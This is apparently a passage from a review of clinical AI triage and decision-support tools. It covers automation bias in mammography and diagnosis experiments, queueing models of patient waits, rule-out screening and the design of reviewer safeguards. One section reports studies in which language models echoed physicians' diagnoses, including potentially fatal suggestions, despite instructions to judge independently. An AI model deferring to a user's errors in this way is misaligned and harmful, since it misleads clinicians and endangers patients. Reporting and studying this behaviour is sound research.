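Most experiments on automation bias have studied explicit wrong answers. In the best known, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

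| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped but was far from full protection against the tool's errors. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

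These falls are the difference between the radiologists' scores with right advice and with wrong advice. Neither column shows how they would have done alone, so the falls don't measure the harm done by wrong advice. Suppose the inexperienced group would have rated half the mammograms correctly without help. Right suggestions would then have raised their score by 30 points, and wrong ones would have lowered it by 30. The harm would be the full 60 points only if right suggestions had not helped them at all.

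A 2026 simulation led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan comes closer to isolating the harm. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first unaided and later with AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, an error small enough to be plausible. In half of these cases, the radiologists saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and they followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%).

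For the other half, the radiologists gave their own rating before seeing the AI's. In 33.9% of these readings (61 of 180), a radiologist who had already given the right answer changed it to match the AI's wrong one. This is the stronger finding because these radiologists were clearly swayed, whereas a reader who agrees with a wrong rating on first sight may have made the same mistake independently. It is also good evidence that anchoring is separate from lazy searching, since these radiologists had already done the search.

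The least experienced pair followed wrong ratings in 41.7% of the readings in which they saw the AI's answer first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced pair. With two radiologists in each group, that difference could easily be down to the individuals. (Heat maps showing which parts of the image had most influenced the software roughly halved both kinds of error.)

For candidate lists, the most relevant commission error is accepting a false flag. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested this with nine readers, who looked at brain scans with and without AI. In some scans that had no aneurysm (a bulge in an artery that can burst), the software had marked one. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced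 readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had its own unaided readings for comparison, so the drop among inexperienced readers is probably a real effect of the false flags, but that group had only three readers, too few to estimate the size of the effect in general.

Physicians trained in AI seem to be misled by its errors too. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

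Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors planted in half of the cases scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages understate the effect of the errors because they include the second group's error-free cases. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, its first choice was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

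All the physicians in the trial had taken the course and received AI advice, so the trial can't show how much the training helped or how they would have done without the advice. If they would have scored 73% unaided, the half-wrong advice did no harm overall, and the gap between the groups reflects only the benefit of good advice.

### Would a wrong colleague do the same harm?

In a reply to this trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician who reads a mistaken referral letter may also reach the wrong diagnosis, but people don't call that automation bias.

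Sánchez describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The wrong advice reduced the physicians' accuracy to a similar extent under both labels.

An experiment to separate the effect of automation from the effect of wrong information would need at least three groups working on the same cases. One would get no advice, one would get wrong advice labelled as coming from AI, and one would get the same wrong advice labelled as coming from a named colleague. Comparing the first group with the other two would show how much harm the wrong information does. Any difference between the AI group and the colleague group would show what automation adds. To test omission errors in the same way, researchers could tell some readers that the software had found nothing on a scan and tell others that a colleague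 had found nothing.

For a hospital, the more useful comparison is with clinicians who receive no advice, because they represent baseline practice. If a tool leads reviewers to miss patients they would have found alone, it doesn't help those patients that a careless colleague would have had the same effect. The comparison with a colleague's advice does matter when choosing a remedy. If clinicians accept advice too readily in general, warning them about AI in particular will probably do little.

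### When clinicians ignore a correct flag

Clinicians can also give a tool too little weight. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. The largest body of evidence on it comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of about 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*).

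Two radiologists and Lunit's software each assessed every mammogram, and the radiologists could not see each other's results or the software's. If any of the three judged a mammogram abnormal, two radiologists met to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. At this meeting they could see the software's score and its marks. The trial's later paper, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, sorts the mammograms by who had flagged them:

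| Flagged by | Mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| Software and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not the software | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

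The radiologists were about three times as likely to recall a woman when a colleague had flagged her as when only the software had. Yet among the women they recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged only by the software, so the radiologists seem to have been wrong to trust their colleagues' flags more.

The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the radiologists chose whom to recall. If they recalled only the most suspicious 5% of the women the software flagged, many of those recalled would have cancer even if the other 95% were all healthy. The 22% therefore can't be applied to the 1,800 women whom the software alone flagged and the radiologists sent home. Those women had no further tests, so nobody knew at the time how many had cancer.

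The software's flags may also have been harder to confirm by eye, because two radiologists had already looked at each of these mammograms and seen nothing. The researchers acknowledge in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* that such images may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, in which case a low recall rate needn't mean mistrust. The 2023 paper also suggests that the meeting was "nudged towards a negative decision" because everyone knew that two colleagues had found nothing, which would mean that they trusted their colleagues too much rather than the software too little.

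Dividing by all flagged women, instead of only those recalled, avoids part of the problem. 19 cancers were found among the 1,886 women the software flagged (1.0%), and 9 among the 1,858 the lone radiologist flagged (0.5%). The software's flags led to about twice as many cancers being found, with a third as many recalls. Some of that advantage comes from in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do harm. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports invasive cancer in 13% of the recalled women flagged by the software and 3.07% of those flagged by the radiologist, which works out at about 11 women and 8.

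The stronger test is to follow the women who were sent home. If cancers later appear more often among the 1,800 flagged by the software than among the 1,595 flagged by one radiologist, the radiologists at the meetings were dismissing the wrong flags. The researchers planned this follow-up, but its results are not yet available. So far, the trial shows that these radiologists treated the two kinds of flag differently. It suggests, but does not prove, that they should have recalled more of the women the software flagged.

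The table also shows that clinicians don't always defer to the software when it flags nothing. When both radiologists had flagged a mammogram and the software had not, the meeting still recalled 57% of the women, and only 9 of those 360 had cancer. Giving more weight to the missing software flag would have spared many women a recall. Clinicians seem to discount a missing flag once a colleague has pointed to something. The danger of omission errors comes earlier, when one person is deciding whether there is anything to see.

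### From the laboratory to the clinic

The tools in these experiments were wrong in 47% of Taib's cases, 50% of the cases in one arm of the Pakistani trial, and 30% in the studies by Dratsch and Pesapane, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. No patient's care depended on the answers, so readers may have made less effort than they would in a clinic, which would exaggerate the bias.

A test set also changes how people read. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reading a set with a high proportion of cancers called mammograms suspicious much more readily than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. The unaided sensitivity of 71% in Taib's experiment may therefore be higher than the same readers would achieve in ordinary practice. If so, the tool's errors would have less room to lower their sensitivity there.

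However, clinicians could be worse at catching errors when errors are rare, because a reader who has seen the software be right for six months has less reason to stay alert than one who catches a mistake every few minutes. In an editorial on Taib's study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might not notice when a software update makes it worse.

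Clinicians who use a tool in practice also have time to learn its error patterns, but they learn mostly about its false alarms because they rarely find out about its misses. After a few weeks, Stanford's hospitalists would know that the tool tends to flag patients with mild hypertension. Experience with a tool should therefore reduce commission errors, but omission errors could persist or even grow. No study described here has followed clinicians for long enough to test this.

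There is little evidence from routine care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians caught the mistake in three-quarters of cases. In the other quarter they made a commission error by accepting the wrong reading, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

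On vigilance, Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one bowel growth that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The mix of patients may have changed, and the study measured what happens when the tool is absent, not when it is running but flags nothing. Still, the result suggests that habits formed with a tool can weaken clinicians' searching without it.

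ScreenTrustCAD allows a rough estimate of how many cancers omission errors could cause radiologists to miss in real screening. The trial found 269 cancers, including 23 that radiologists flagged and the software did not. The radiologists read those mammograms without seeing the software's output. If they had seen it and lost as much sensitivity as Taib's readers did in the laboratory, they would have missed about 10 of the 23. The software alone flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed, so even with an effect that large, it would have added more detections than it prevented.

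The MASAI trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women, in which radiologists did use AI while reading, is consistent with this estimate. Sánchez reports that cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI than without it. If radiologists had missed many cancers because the AI didn't flag them, cancers found between rounds should have been more common with AI.

### Omission or commission on a candidate list?

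None of these experiments used a list of patients drawn from hospital records, so any conclusion about candidate lists is indirect. More studies have demonstrated commission errors, and Pesapane's finding that radiologists abandoned their own correct answers is hard to dismiss. But in most of those studies the tool supplied a finished judgement, such as a rating or a diagnosis, whereas a flag on a candidate list marks a patient for the reviewer to check. The reviewer can read the quoted sentence, open the note and compare it with the criterion, which is much easier than judging a shadow on a mammogram.

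The available evidence suggests that clinicians who review such lists don't simply accept every patient the tool picks. Stanford's physicians rejected 42% of the flagged patients they gave a response on. Investigators at Cleveland Clinic rejected only 3 of 46, but as Sánchez points out, reviewers may rarely overrule a tool because they are uncritical or because the tool is accurate. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust and reliance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians.

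Clinicians tend to discover a commission error on a list. The hospitalist visits the patient and finds the visit wasn't needed, or the trial team finds a reason for exclusion at the first appointment. After an omission error, nothing happens to prompt a correction.

Omission errors are therefore the better supported concern for candidate lists, even though fewer experiments have studied them. The direct evidence comes from Taib's ten readers and older work on computer-aided detection, and it is enough to plan for these errors but not to quantify them. They are also more likely with a list than in Taib's experiment, because his readers had to look at every mammogram, while a busy reviewer may never open an unflagged chart.

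Even with an accurate tool, a hospital may miss more eligible patients because reviewers reject correct flags than because the tool fails to flag them. At Stanford, physicians wrongly rejected an estimated 100 eligible patients, while the tool missed about 86. At their old rate of 55%, physicians would have found about 47 of those 86 without the tool. Omission errors, in which physicians miss patients because the tool didn't flag them, could therefore account for at most about 47 missed patients, even if nobody had opened a single chart marked Negative.

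A wrong rejection often leaves a patient where they would have been anyway, but an omission error takes away a place the patient would have had without the tool.

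## What happens to the patients the tool does not flag?

Patients the tool doesn't flag may wait longer if it reorders the queue, get less attention if it draws up a list, or never have a person look at their scan or chart if it is used to rule cases out.

### Waiting behind the flagged scans

FDA researchers have worked out how long patients wait in a reordered queue. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, compare the same stream of scans with and without a triage tool. Scans arrive at random, and with the tool every flagged scan goes ahead of every unflagged one. Sick patients then wait, on average:

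Wait of the sick = sensitivity × wait for flagged scans + (1 − sensitivity) × wait for unflagged scans

The two waits on the right depend on how busy the department is and how many scans the tool flags. Suppose one radiologist takes 10 minutes a scan on average, is busy 90% of the time, and finishes the scan in hand before opening a flagged one. The tool flags 20% of scans. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give equations for this way of working. With *S* for the average reading time, *b* for the share of time the radiologist is busy and *f* for the share of scans flagged, they simplify to:

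- without the tool, *S* × *b* / (1 − *b*)
- for flagged scans, *S* × *b* / (1 − *f* × *b*)
- for unflagged scans, *S* × *b* / ((1 − *f* × *b*) × (1 − *b*))

| Average wait in minutes | Radiologist busy 90% of the time | Radiologist busy 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without the tool | 90 | 10 |
| Flagged scans | 11 | 5.6 |
| Unflagged scans | 110 | 11.1 |
| Sick patients, if sensitivity is 90% | 21 | 6.1 |

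With the tool, sick patients in the busy department wait 21 minutes on average instead of 90. The nine in ten whom the tool flags wait 11 minutes, but the one in ten it misses wait 110, 20 minutes longer than before. Thompson and colleagues cite stroke research in which about 4 more patients in 100 ended up less disabled for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment began. If delay does harm at the same rate, the extra 20 minutes would leave about 5 in 100 missed stroke patients more disabled.

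The quieter department has hardly any queue, so the tool shortens the wait for flagged patients by only about 4 minutes and lengthens it for unflagged patients by about 1 minute.

The tool in this example doesn't make the radiologist any faster, so it can shorten some patients' waits only by lengthening others'. The fifth of scans that are flagged wait 11 minutes and the rest wait 110, so the average is still 90. If the tool flagged sick patients no more often than anyone else, their average wait would also stay at 90 minutes. The break-even sensitivity, above which sick patients wait less on average than they would without the tool, therefore equals the share of scans flagged, here 20%, however busy the department is.

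That standard is very easy to meet. A tool that flagged only 30% of sick patients would cut the average wait for all sick patients to 80 minutes, even though the other 70% would wait longer. A shorter average wait for sick patients is therefore poor evidence that the patients the tool misses are safe.

The low bar also assumes that the hospital read scans in order of arrival, but many hospitals already put urgent cases first. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, a 2026 study from the Welsh health service, found that ordinary triage had put 34 of 40 stomach cancers (85%) in the urgent pathway. The other six were in the routine queue, where the median wait reached 26 working days at the slowest site. Software flagged all 40 in a simulation. A tool that replaced the existing triage there would have to beat 85% rather than 20%.

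Thompson and colleagues assume that the radiologist stops reading the current scan whenever a flagged one arrives. In the worked example, that would cut the wait for flagged scans to about 2 minutes and raise the wait for unflagged scans to 112 minutes. A department whose radiologists prefer to finish the current scan first can expect a smaller reduction in the wait for flagged scans than this version of the model predicts.

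Reading speed can affect unflagged patients more than their place in line does. If the tool also cut the average reading time from 10 minutes to 9, unflagged scans in the busy department would wait 46 minutes, about half as long as before the department installed it. If checking false alarms instead added half a minute to the 10-minute average, unflagged scans would wait 222 minutes, because a radiologist who is already busy 90% of the time has almost no spare time.

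Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, tested a tool in Singapore that reorders chest X-rays and drafts reports. Normal X-rays went to the back of the list but still got their reports sooner, because the median time to write a report fell from 2 minutes to about half a minute. The size of the gain is doubtful because the radiologists were rereading X-rays they had already reported, and waiting times were measured from the start of the reading session instead of from the patient's scan.

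### What hospitals measured

If the model is right, triage tools should help busy departments and do little for quiet ones. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* at the University of Chicago, where Aidoc's software moves chest scans that may show a pulmonary embolism (a clot in a lung artery) up the queue. For scans that did show a clot, the average report turnaround time in working hours fell from 68.9 minutes before the software to 46.7 after it. On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

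The model predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes, close to the observed 22.2 and 2.8. This match supports the model less than it seems to, because the prediction assumes three radiologists were on duty and nobody recorded the actual number. The department usually had three or four, and with four the model predicts almost no saving in working hours.

The difference between the savings in busy and quiet periods is also uncertain. It is 19 minutes, with a 95% range from about −2 to 41. The period with the software began around the end of 2019, so the pandemic may also have changed the workload. I still think the model is probably right here, mostly because there is little waiting time to save when few scans are in the queue.

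The Chicago study timed only scans with a clot and didn't separate those the software missed, so it can't show how unflagged patients fared. They probably waited only slightly longer. Only 0.3% of all the examinations these radiologists read showed a clot, and given its published accuracy, the software would have flagged about one examination in 200. Moving so few ahead can lengthen the average wait for the rest by only about 1%, or roughly half a minute for each hour of waiting.

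Other hospitals have had mixed results:

- Topff and colleagues, whom the Chicago study cites, looked at clots that turned up on scans ordered for other reasons. The median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes, over five days, to 148.
- AuntMinnie's *ARRS* describes a study of 484 emergency patients with more dangerous clots. Reports took just over an hour both before and after the hospital adopted AI.
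- Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* covers nearly 10,000 head scans in Alabama. Reports on scans that showed bleeding took longer on average with the tool.

The first two results fit the model, since a five-day queue has far more waiting time to cut than a one-hour queue. The Alabama result doesn't fit unless the tool also slowed the reading or something else in the department changed.

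Even if an X-ray is read much sooner, the patient may not get the next test any sooner. In the LungIMPACT trial (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*), researchers randomly assigned days to either reading flagged chest X-rays first or reading them all in the usual order. The median time from X-ray to CT scan was 53 days in both groups. Most of that wait presumably came after the radiologist read the X-ray.

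### Several tools in one queue

A tool for one disease also moves patients with other diseases down the queue. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled a queue of brain scans from patients with three emergencies: a blocked large artery, a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding under the brain's outer covering) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain itself). There was a triage tool for each of the first two but none for the third.

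Patients with the first two conditions waited much less. Those with a subarachnoid haemorrhage waited longer, although no tool had made a mistake about them, since none checked for their disease. For a single radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and takes 30 minutes a scan, putting the paper's inputs into its equations gives average savings of more than 100 minutes for each of the first two groups. The third group waits about 24 minutes longer, on top of two hours.

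Ranking the tools by urgency doesn't help patients whose scans aren't flagged, since it only changes the order among flagged scans. A less specific tool for subdural haemorrhage does help some patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, because it flags their scans by accident. Nobody has yet checked these predictions against a real department with several tools. A hospital that already has one tool and is thinking of buying another should at least list the urgent conditions that neither covers, and estimate how much longer patients with those conditions will wait.

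### Missing from the list

Unlike a scan waiting to be read, an unflagged patient's chart is not in a queue, so nobody has to open it by any particular time. Reviewers may also search less once a tool is running, as the mammogram readers in Taib's study seem to have done.

The harm to a patient the tool misses depends on how long clinicians have to catch the error. For a patient who needs a hospitalist before surgery, they have one day. For a trial candidate, they have until recruitment closes. The tool's label can also go out of date, as it did for the two Stanford patients who developed complications after the tool had run.

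### When nobody looks at the rest

A miss that delays a patient by 20 minutes when the tool orders a queue can leave them untreated when the tool is used to rule patients out. *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow* (2023) compared stroke software with radiologists. Used alone, the software would have missed 11 blocked arteries that doctors could have treated by removing the clot. Eight of the 11 were in the M2 segment, a smaller branch beyond the artery's main trunk (M1).

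*Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a 2026 review, reports a similar gap elsewhere, with a sensitivity of 69.2% for M2 blockages and over 87.3% for M1. In the busy queue above, those rates would mean average waits of about 41 and 24 minutes, both much shorter than 90. If the tool were used to rule out blockages, about three in ten M2 patients would go untreated unless someone suspected a stroke for another reason.

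Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, simulated rule-out use on 6,904 photographs of the retina from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists had read every photograph without AI. If the software cleared a photograph, the simulation counted it as negative, whatever the specialist had found. It compared each specialist with the agreed answer of the other two.

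| Disease | Average sensitivity, specialists alone | Average sensitivity, with rule-out | Photographs still needing a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy (damage to retinal blood vessels) | 91.7% | 88.4% | 7–8% |
| Age-related macular degeneration (damage to central vision) | 85.7% | 84.5% | 14–17% |
| Retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein) | 98.1% | 98.1% | 12% |

All three specialists found diabetic retinopathy in 417 photographs, and the software cleared 15 of them (3.6%). It cleared 8 of the 552 in which all three found macular degeneration, and none of the 305 in which all three found a vein occlusion, though zero misses in 305 is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 1%. The company had set the software's thresholds to catch 99% of each disease on earlier images. The software fell short of that target for diabetic retinopathy in the cases where all three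 specialists agreed.

A more cautious threshold, which aimed for 99.5%, helped more with diabetic retinopathy than with macular degeneration. For diabetic retinopathy, it cut the loss of sensitivity from about 3 percentage points to 1, and specialists had to read only about one more photograph in 100. For macular degeneration, it recovered little of the lost sensitivity, and the share of photographs needing a specialist rose to 18–22%.

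Of the seven photographs that specialists labelled as macular degeneration but the software cleared for all three diseases, three showed patches of damage from severe short-sightedness. The specialists had no separate label for this damage, so they chose the nearest one. The software's result was arguably correct for macular degeneration, but these patients still had damaged retinas and nobody would have told them. Two of the five missed photographs with diabetic retinopathy showed advanced or laser-treated disease, so not all the misses were subtle. A specialist who reads a photograph can also notice glaucoma, which this software does not check for.

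Rule-out did benefit people without disease. One specialist wrongly diagnosed macular degeneration in 473 photographs when working alone and in 234 when the software screened them first. This reduction would have spared people needless referrals.

The simulation probably makes rule-out look better than it would be in a clinic. It left out photographs on which the two comparison specialists disagreed. These were up to 12% of the photographs for macular degeneration and are likely to be the hard ones. The hospital would also need to look for all three diseases at once, so a specialist would have to read every photograph flagged for any of them, or 28–30% of the total. Some patients with a missed disease would still have their photographs read, because the software may flag the same eye for another disease. VUNO, which makes the software, employs one of the researchers.

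### Mammograms with a low score

The numbers are much larger for mammography. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025), software scored past examinations in which radiologists had found 5,977 cancers. The table shows how many of those cancers would have been missed if nobody had read the lowest-scoring examinations. The last column was calculated for this report from these counts.

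| Examinations ruled out | Radiologist-found cancers among them | Extra readings saved for each extra cancer lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 24,000 |
| Lowest 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 2,400 |
| Lowest 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 1,100 |
| Lowest 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 460 |

Removing the lowest-scoring half of exams from the workload would miss very few cancers, but each further reduction of the same size would miss more. Ruling out the lowest 70% would also leave unread the exams for 625 of the 1,812 cancers that came to light between screening rounds, though radiologists had missed those cancers anyway.

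A tool that sorts examinations into a few fixed classes offers less choice. Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) describes a University of California, Los Angeles, study of software that rates each mammogram as low, intermediate or elevated risk. Among 26,693 standard digital mammograms, ruling out only the low-risk class would have removed 58% of the readings and left 6% of cancers unread. Ruling out the intermediate class as well would have removed 86% of the readings and left 26% of cancers unread. Radiologists missed 11% of cancers when they read every mammogram. Even with 26% of cancers unread, the software's negative predictive value was 99.8%, because this measure is usually high when a disease is rare.

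These are all replays of old examinations. The Spanish trial of 31,301 women described earlier was prospective, but ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, explains in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that every examination also went through standard double reading. That was the right way to protect the women, because none of them depended on the software alone. It also means the trial measured which cancers the software would leave unread but did not show what happens to women whose mammograms nobody reads. According to the abstract by Elías-Cabot, who led the trial, detection rose with standard digital mammography but did not change with tomosynthesis, a layered form of X-ray.

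### Safeguards outside the tool

A hospital can protect unflagged patients without improving the software. Each safeguard catches a different kind of miss, but takes staff time or makes someone else wait.

In a queue, the simplest is a maximum wait, after which any scan goes to the front. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated this with data from a hospital in Hamburg. For a collapsed lung, the most urgent finding, the results were:

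| Order of reading | Average time to report (minutes) | Longest time to report (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 | 890 |
| Flagged first | 36 | 1,178 |
| Flagged first, more sensitive threshold | 37 | 1,293 |
| Flagged first, with a maximum wait | 39 | 979 |

The limit on waiting time cut the worst-case wait by more than three hours and added about three minutes to the average. Making the tool more sensitive didn't shorten the worst-case wait, probably because the few patients it still missed had more false alarms ahead of them. But the limit has to be well above the ordinary wait, because if most scans reach it, the queue goes back to order of arrival and the tool's benefit disappears.

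When a tool is used to rule patients out or to produce a list of candidates, there is no queue. The nearest equivalent is to reassess every patient on a schedule, whether or not the tool flagged them. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) describes how 18 breast cancers that screening had missed were later found in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers. Nine were found on the extra surveillance MRI scans that high-risk women have, eight as lumps that could be felt, and one by chance on a chest scan. The median delay was 239 days.

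Having a person reassess unflagged patients takes a lot of staff time. With the invented tool from earlier sections, staff would read 73 unflagged charts for each eligible patient among them. Rerunning the software takes almost no staff time until it raises new false alarms, and it picks up patients whose condition has changed. It won't do much for a patient whose key diagnosis is missing from the notes, because the diagnosis will still be missing on the second run. The MRI scans found cancers that mammography had missed, partly because MRI is a different test.

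Referral by other routes relies on somebody noticing the patient. A doctor can phone to ask for an urgent reading, a surgeon can request a hospitalist, and a patient can come back with a lump. In the queueing model, urgent requests barely change the time a triage tool saves, even when they make up half of all scans, so a department has no reason to discourage them. They do delay other patients. In the busy department above, about eight scans are waiting at any moment, and moving one from the back to the front delays each of the others by about 10 minutes. This safeguard also favours patients who have confident doctors or who persist in complaining, and it fails if staff refuse requests because the tool's result was negative.

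Reviewers can focus on the patients the tool was least sure about by taking a second look at borderline negatives, as Park and colleagues suggest for retinal photographs. In the Los Angeles study, reading the intermediate class as well as the elevated one would recover about three-quarters of the cancers otherwise left unread, but would require 278 more readings per 1,000 women. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, that is roughly 240 more readings for each cancer recovered.

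The remaining quarter had low scores, so a second look at borderline cases would not find them. Eight of the 18 missed cancers above also had low scores. In the other ten, the software had marked the right part of the breast in only three, so a reader who checked only the marked spots would have missed most of them. A random audit is still needed to count the low-scoring misses.

A screening programme can also have one radiologist, instead of two, read each low-risk mammogram. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this arrangement in the Swedish MASAI trial, where two radiologists still read each high-risk mammogram. In the Spanish trial, software classed about 64% of examinations as low risk. With that split, 1,000 women would need 2,000 readings if two radiologists read every mammogram, about 1,360 if one read each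 low-risk mammogram, and about 730 if none did. Keeping one reader for the low-risk group gives up half of the possible saving in readings, but a radiologist still looks at every woman's mammogram.

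## How should the clinician's review be designed?

A reviewer working through a list can remove false alarms but can't find patients who aren't on it. The hypothetical tool from earlier sections flags 90 of 100 eligible patients, along with 180 ineligible ones. A perfect reviewer would confirm the 90 and reject the 180, but would still miss the 10 eligible patients the tool didn't flag. Real reviewers also wrongly reject some of the 90, and if they reject one in ten, the hospital finds only 81 of the 100 eligible patients.

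A good design lets reviewers keep as many of the 90 as possible and remove most of the 180 in the time they have. Most experiments on this used scans or written cases, so their results suggest what a hospital should try on a candidate list but don't guarantee it will work.

### Judging before or after the tool

Having reviewers make up their minds before they see the tool's answer is an obvious precaution, but it isn't enough by itself. In Pesapane's study, radiologists abandoned a third of their own correct ratings when the software showed them a wrong one.

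Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders. They gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a collaborator. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted their answers into the system and read its response. Both groups could see a summary of where physician and model agreed and disagreed.

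Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, while those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% before seeing it. The three-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first did about 9% better, with a plausible range of 1% to 16%. In the other group, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI and fell in 12.

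The trial isn't a clean test of independent judgement, because in the second group the model could see the physician's answers. Although its instructions were to analyse the case independently, in a sample of 58 cases its output included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. A model that repeats the physician's diagnoses is unlikely to correct mistakes in them.

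Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this copying in 21 configurations of language models on 61 published cases. When the models were given notes from a clinician who had missed the diagnosis, they included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often. GPT-4o also repeated more than three-quarters of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters had classed as potentially fatal.

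The remedy is easy to apply to a candidate list. The hospital can run the tool and save its output before any reviewer enters an opinion, as Stanford does when it runs SCM Navigator the day before surgery.

Keeping the reviewer independent is harder, because they already know that the tool found something for every patient on the list. Reading every chart blind would also use up the time the tool is meant to save. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites the closest evidence, a randomised comparison by Guido and colleagues in which staff working with AI screened cancer patients for trials as accurately as staff who read the charts by hand, and took much less time. It also cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one to the other. A reasonable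 compromise is to show the tool's label on most charts and hide it at first on a small random sample.

### What the reviewer sees

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on whether small changes to the display could limit the harm from wrong advice. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. The "AI" was fake and gave wrong answers on 12 of the X-rays. In one session the radiologists believed that nobody would keep the AI's results, and in another the software drew a box around any suspicious area. The table shows the errors that the five radiologists in the analysis made on those 12 X-rays.

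| Session | Cancers missed when the AI answered "normal" | False alarms when the AI answered "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI, results kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI, results not kept, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI, results kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The box reduced missed cancers, and telling radiologists that nobody would keep the results reduced false alarms. The other differences between the AI sessions could be due to chance.

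The box's effect is odd, because the X-rays with missed cancers had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The missed cancers also come from only four X-rays, or 20 readings per session, so the drop from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings.

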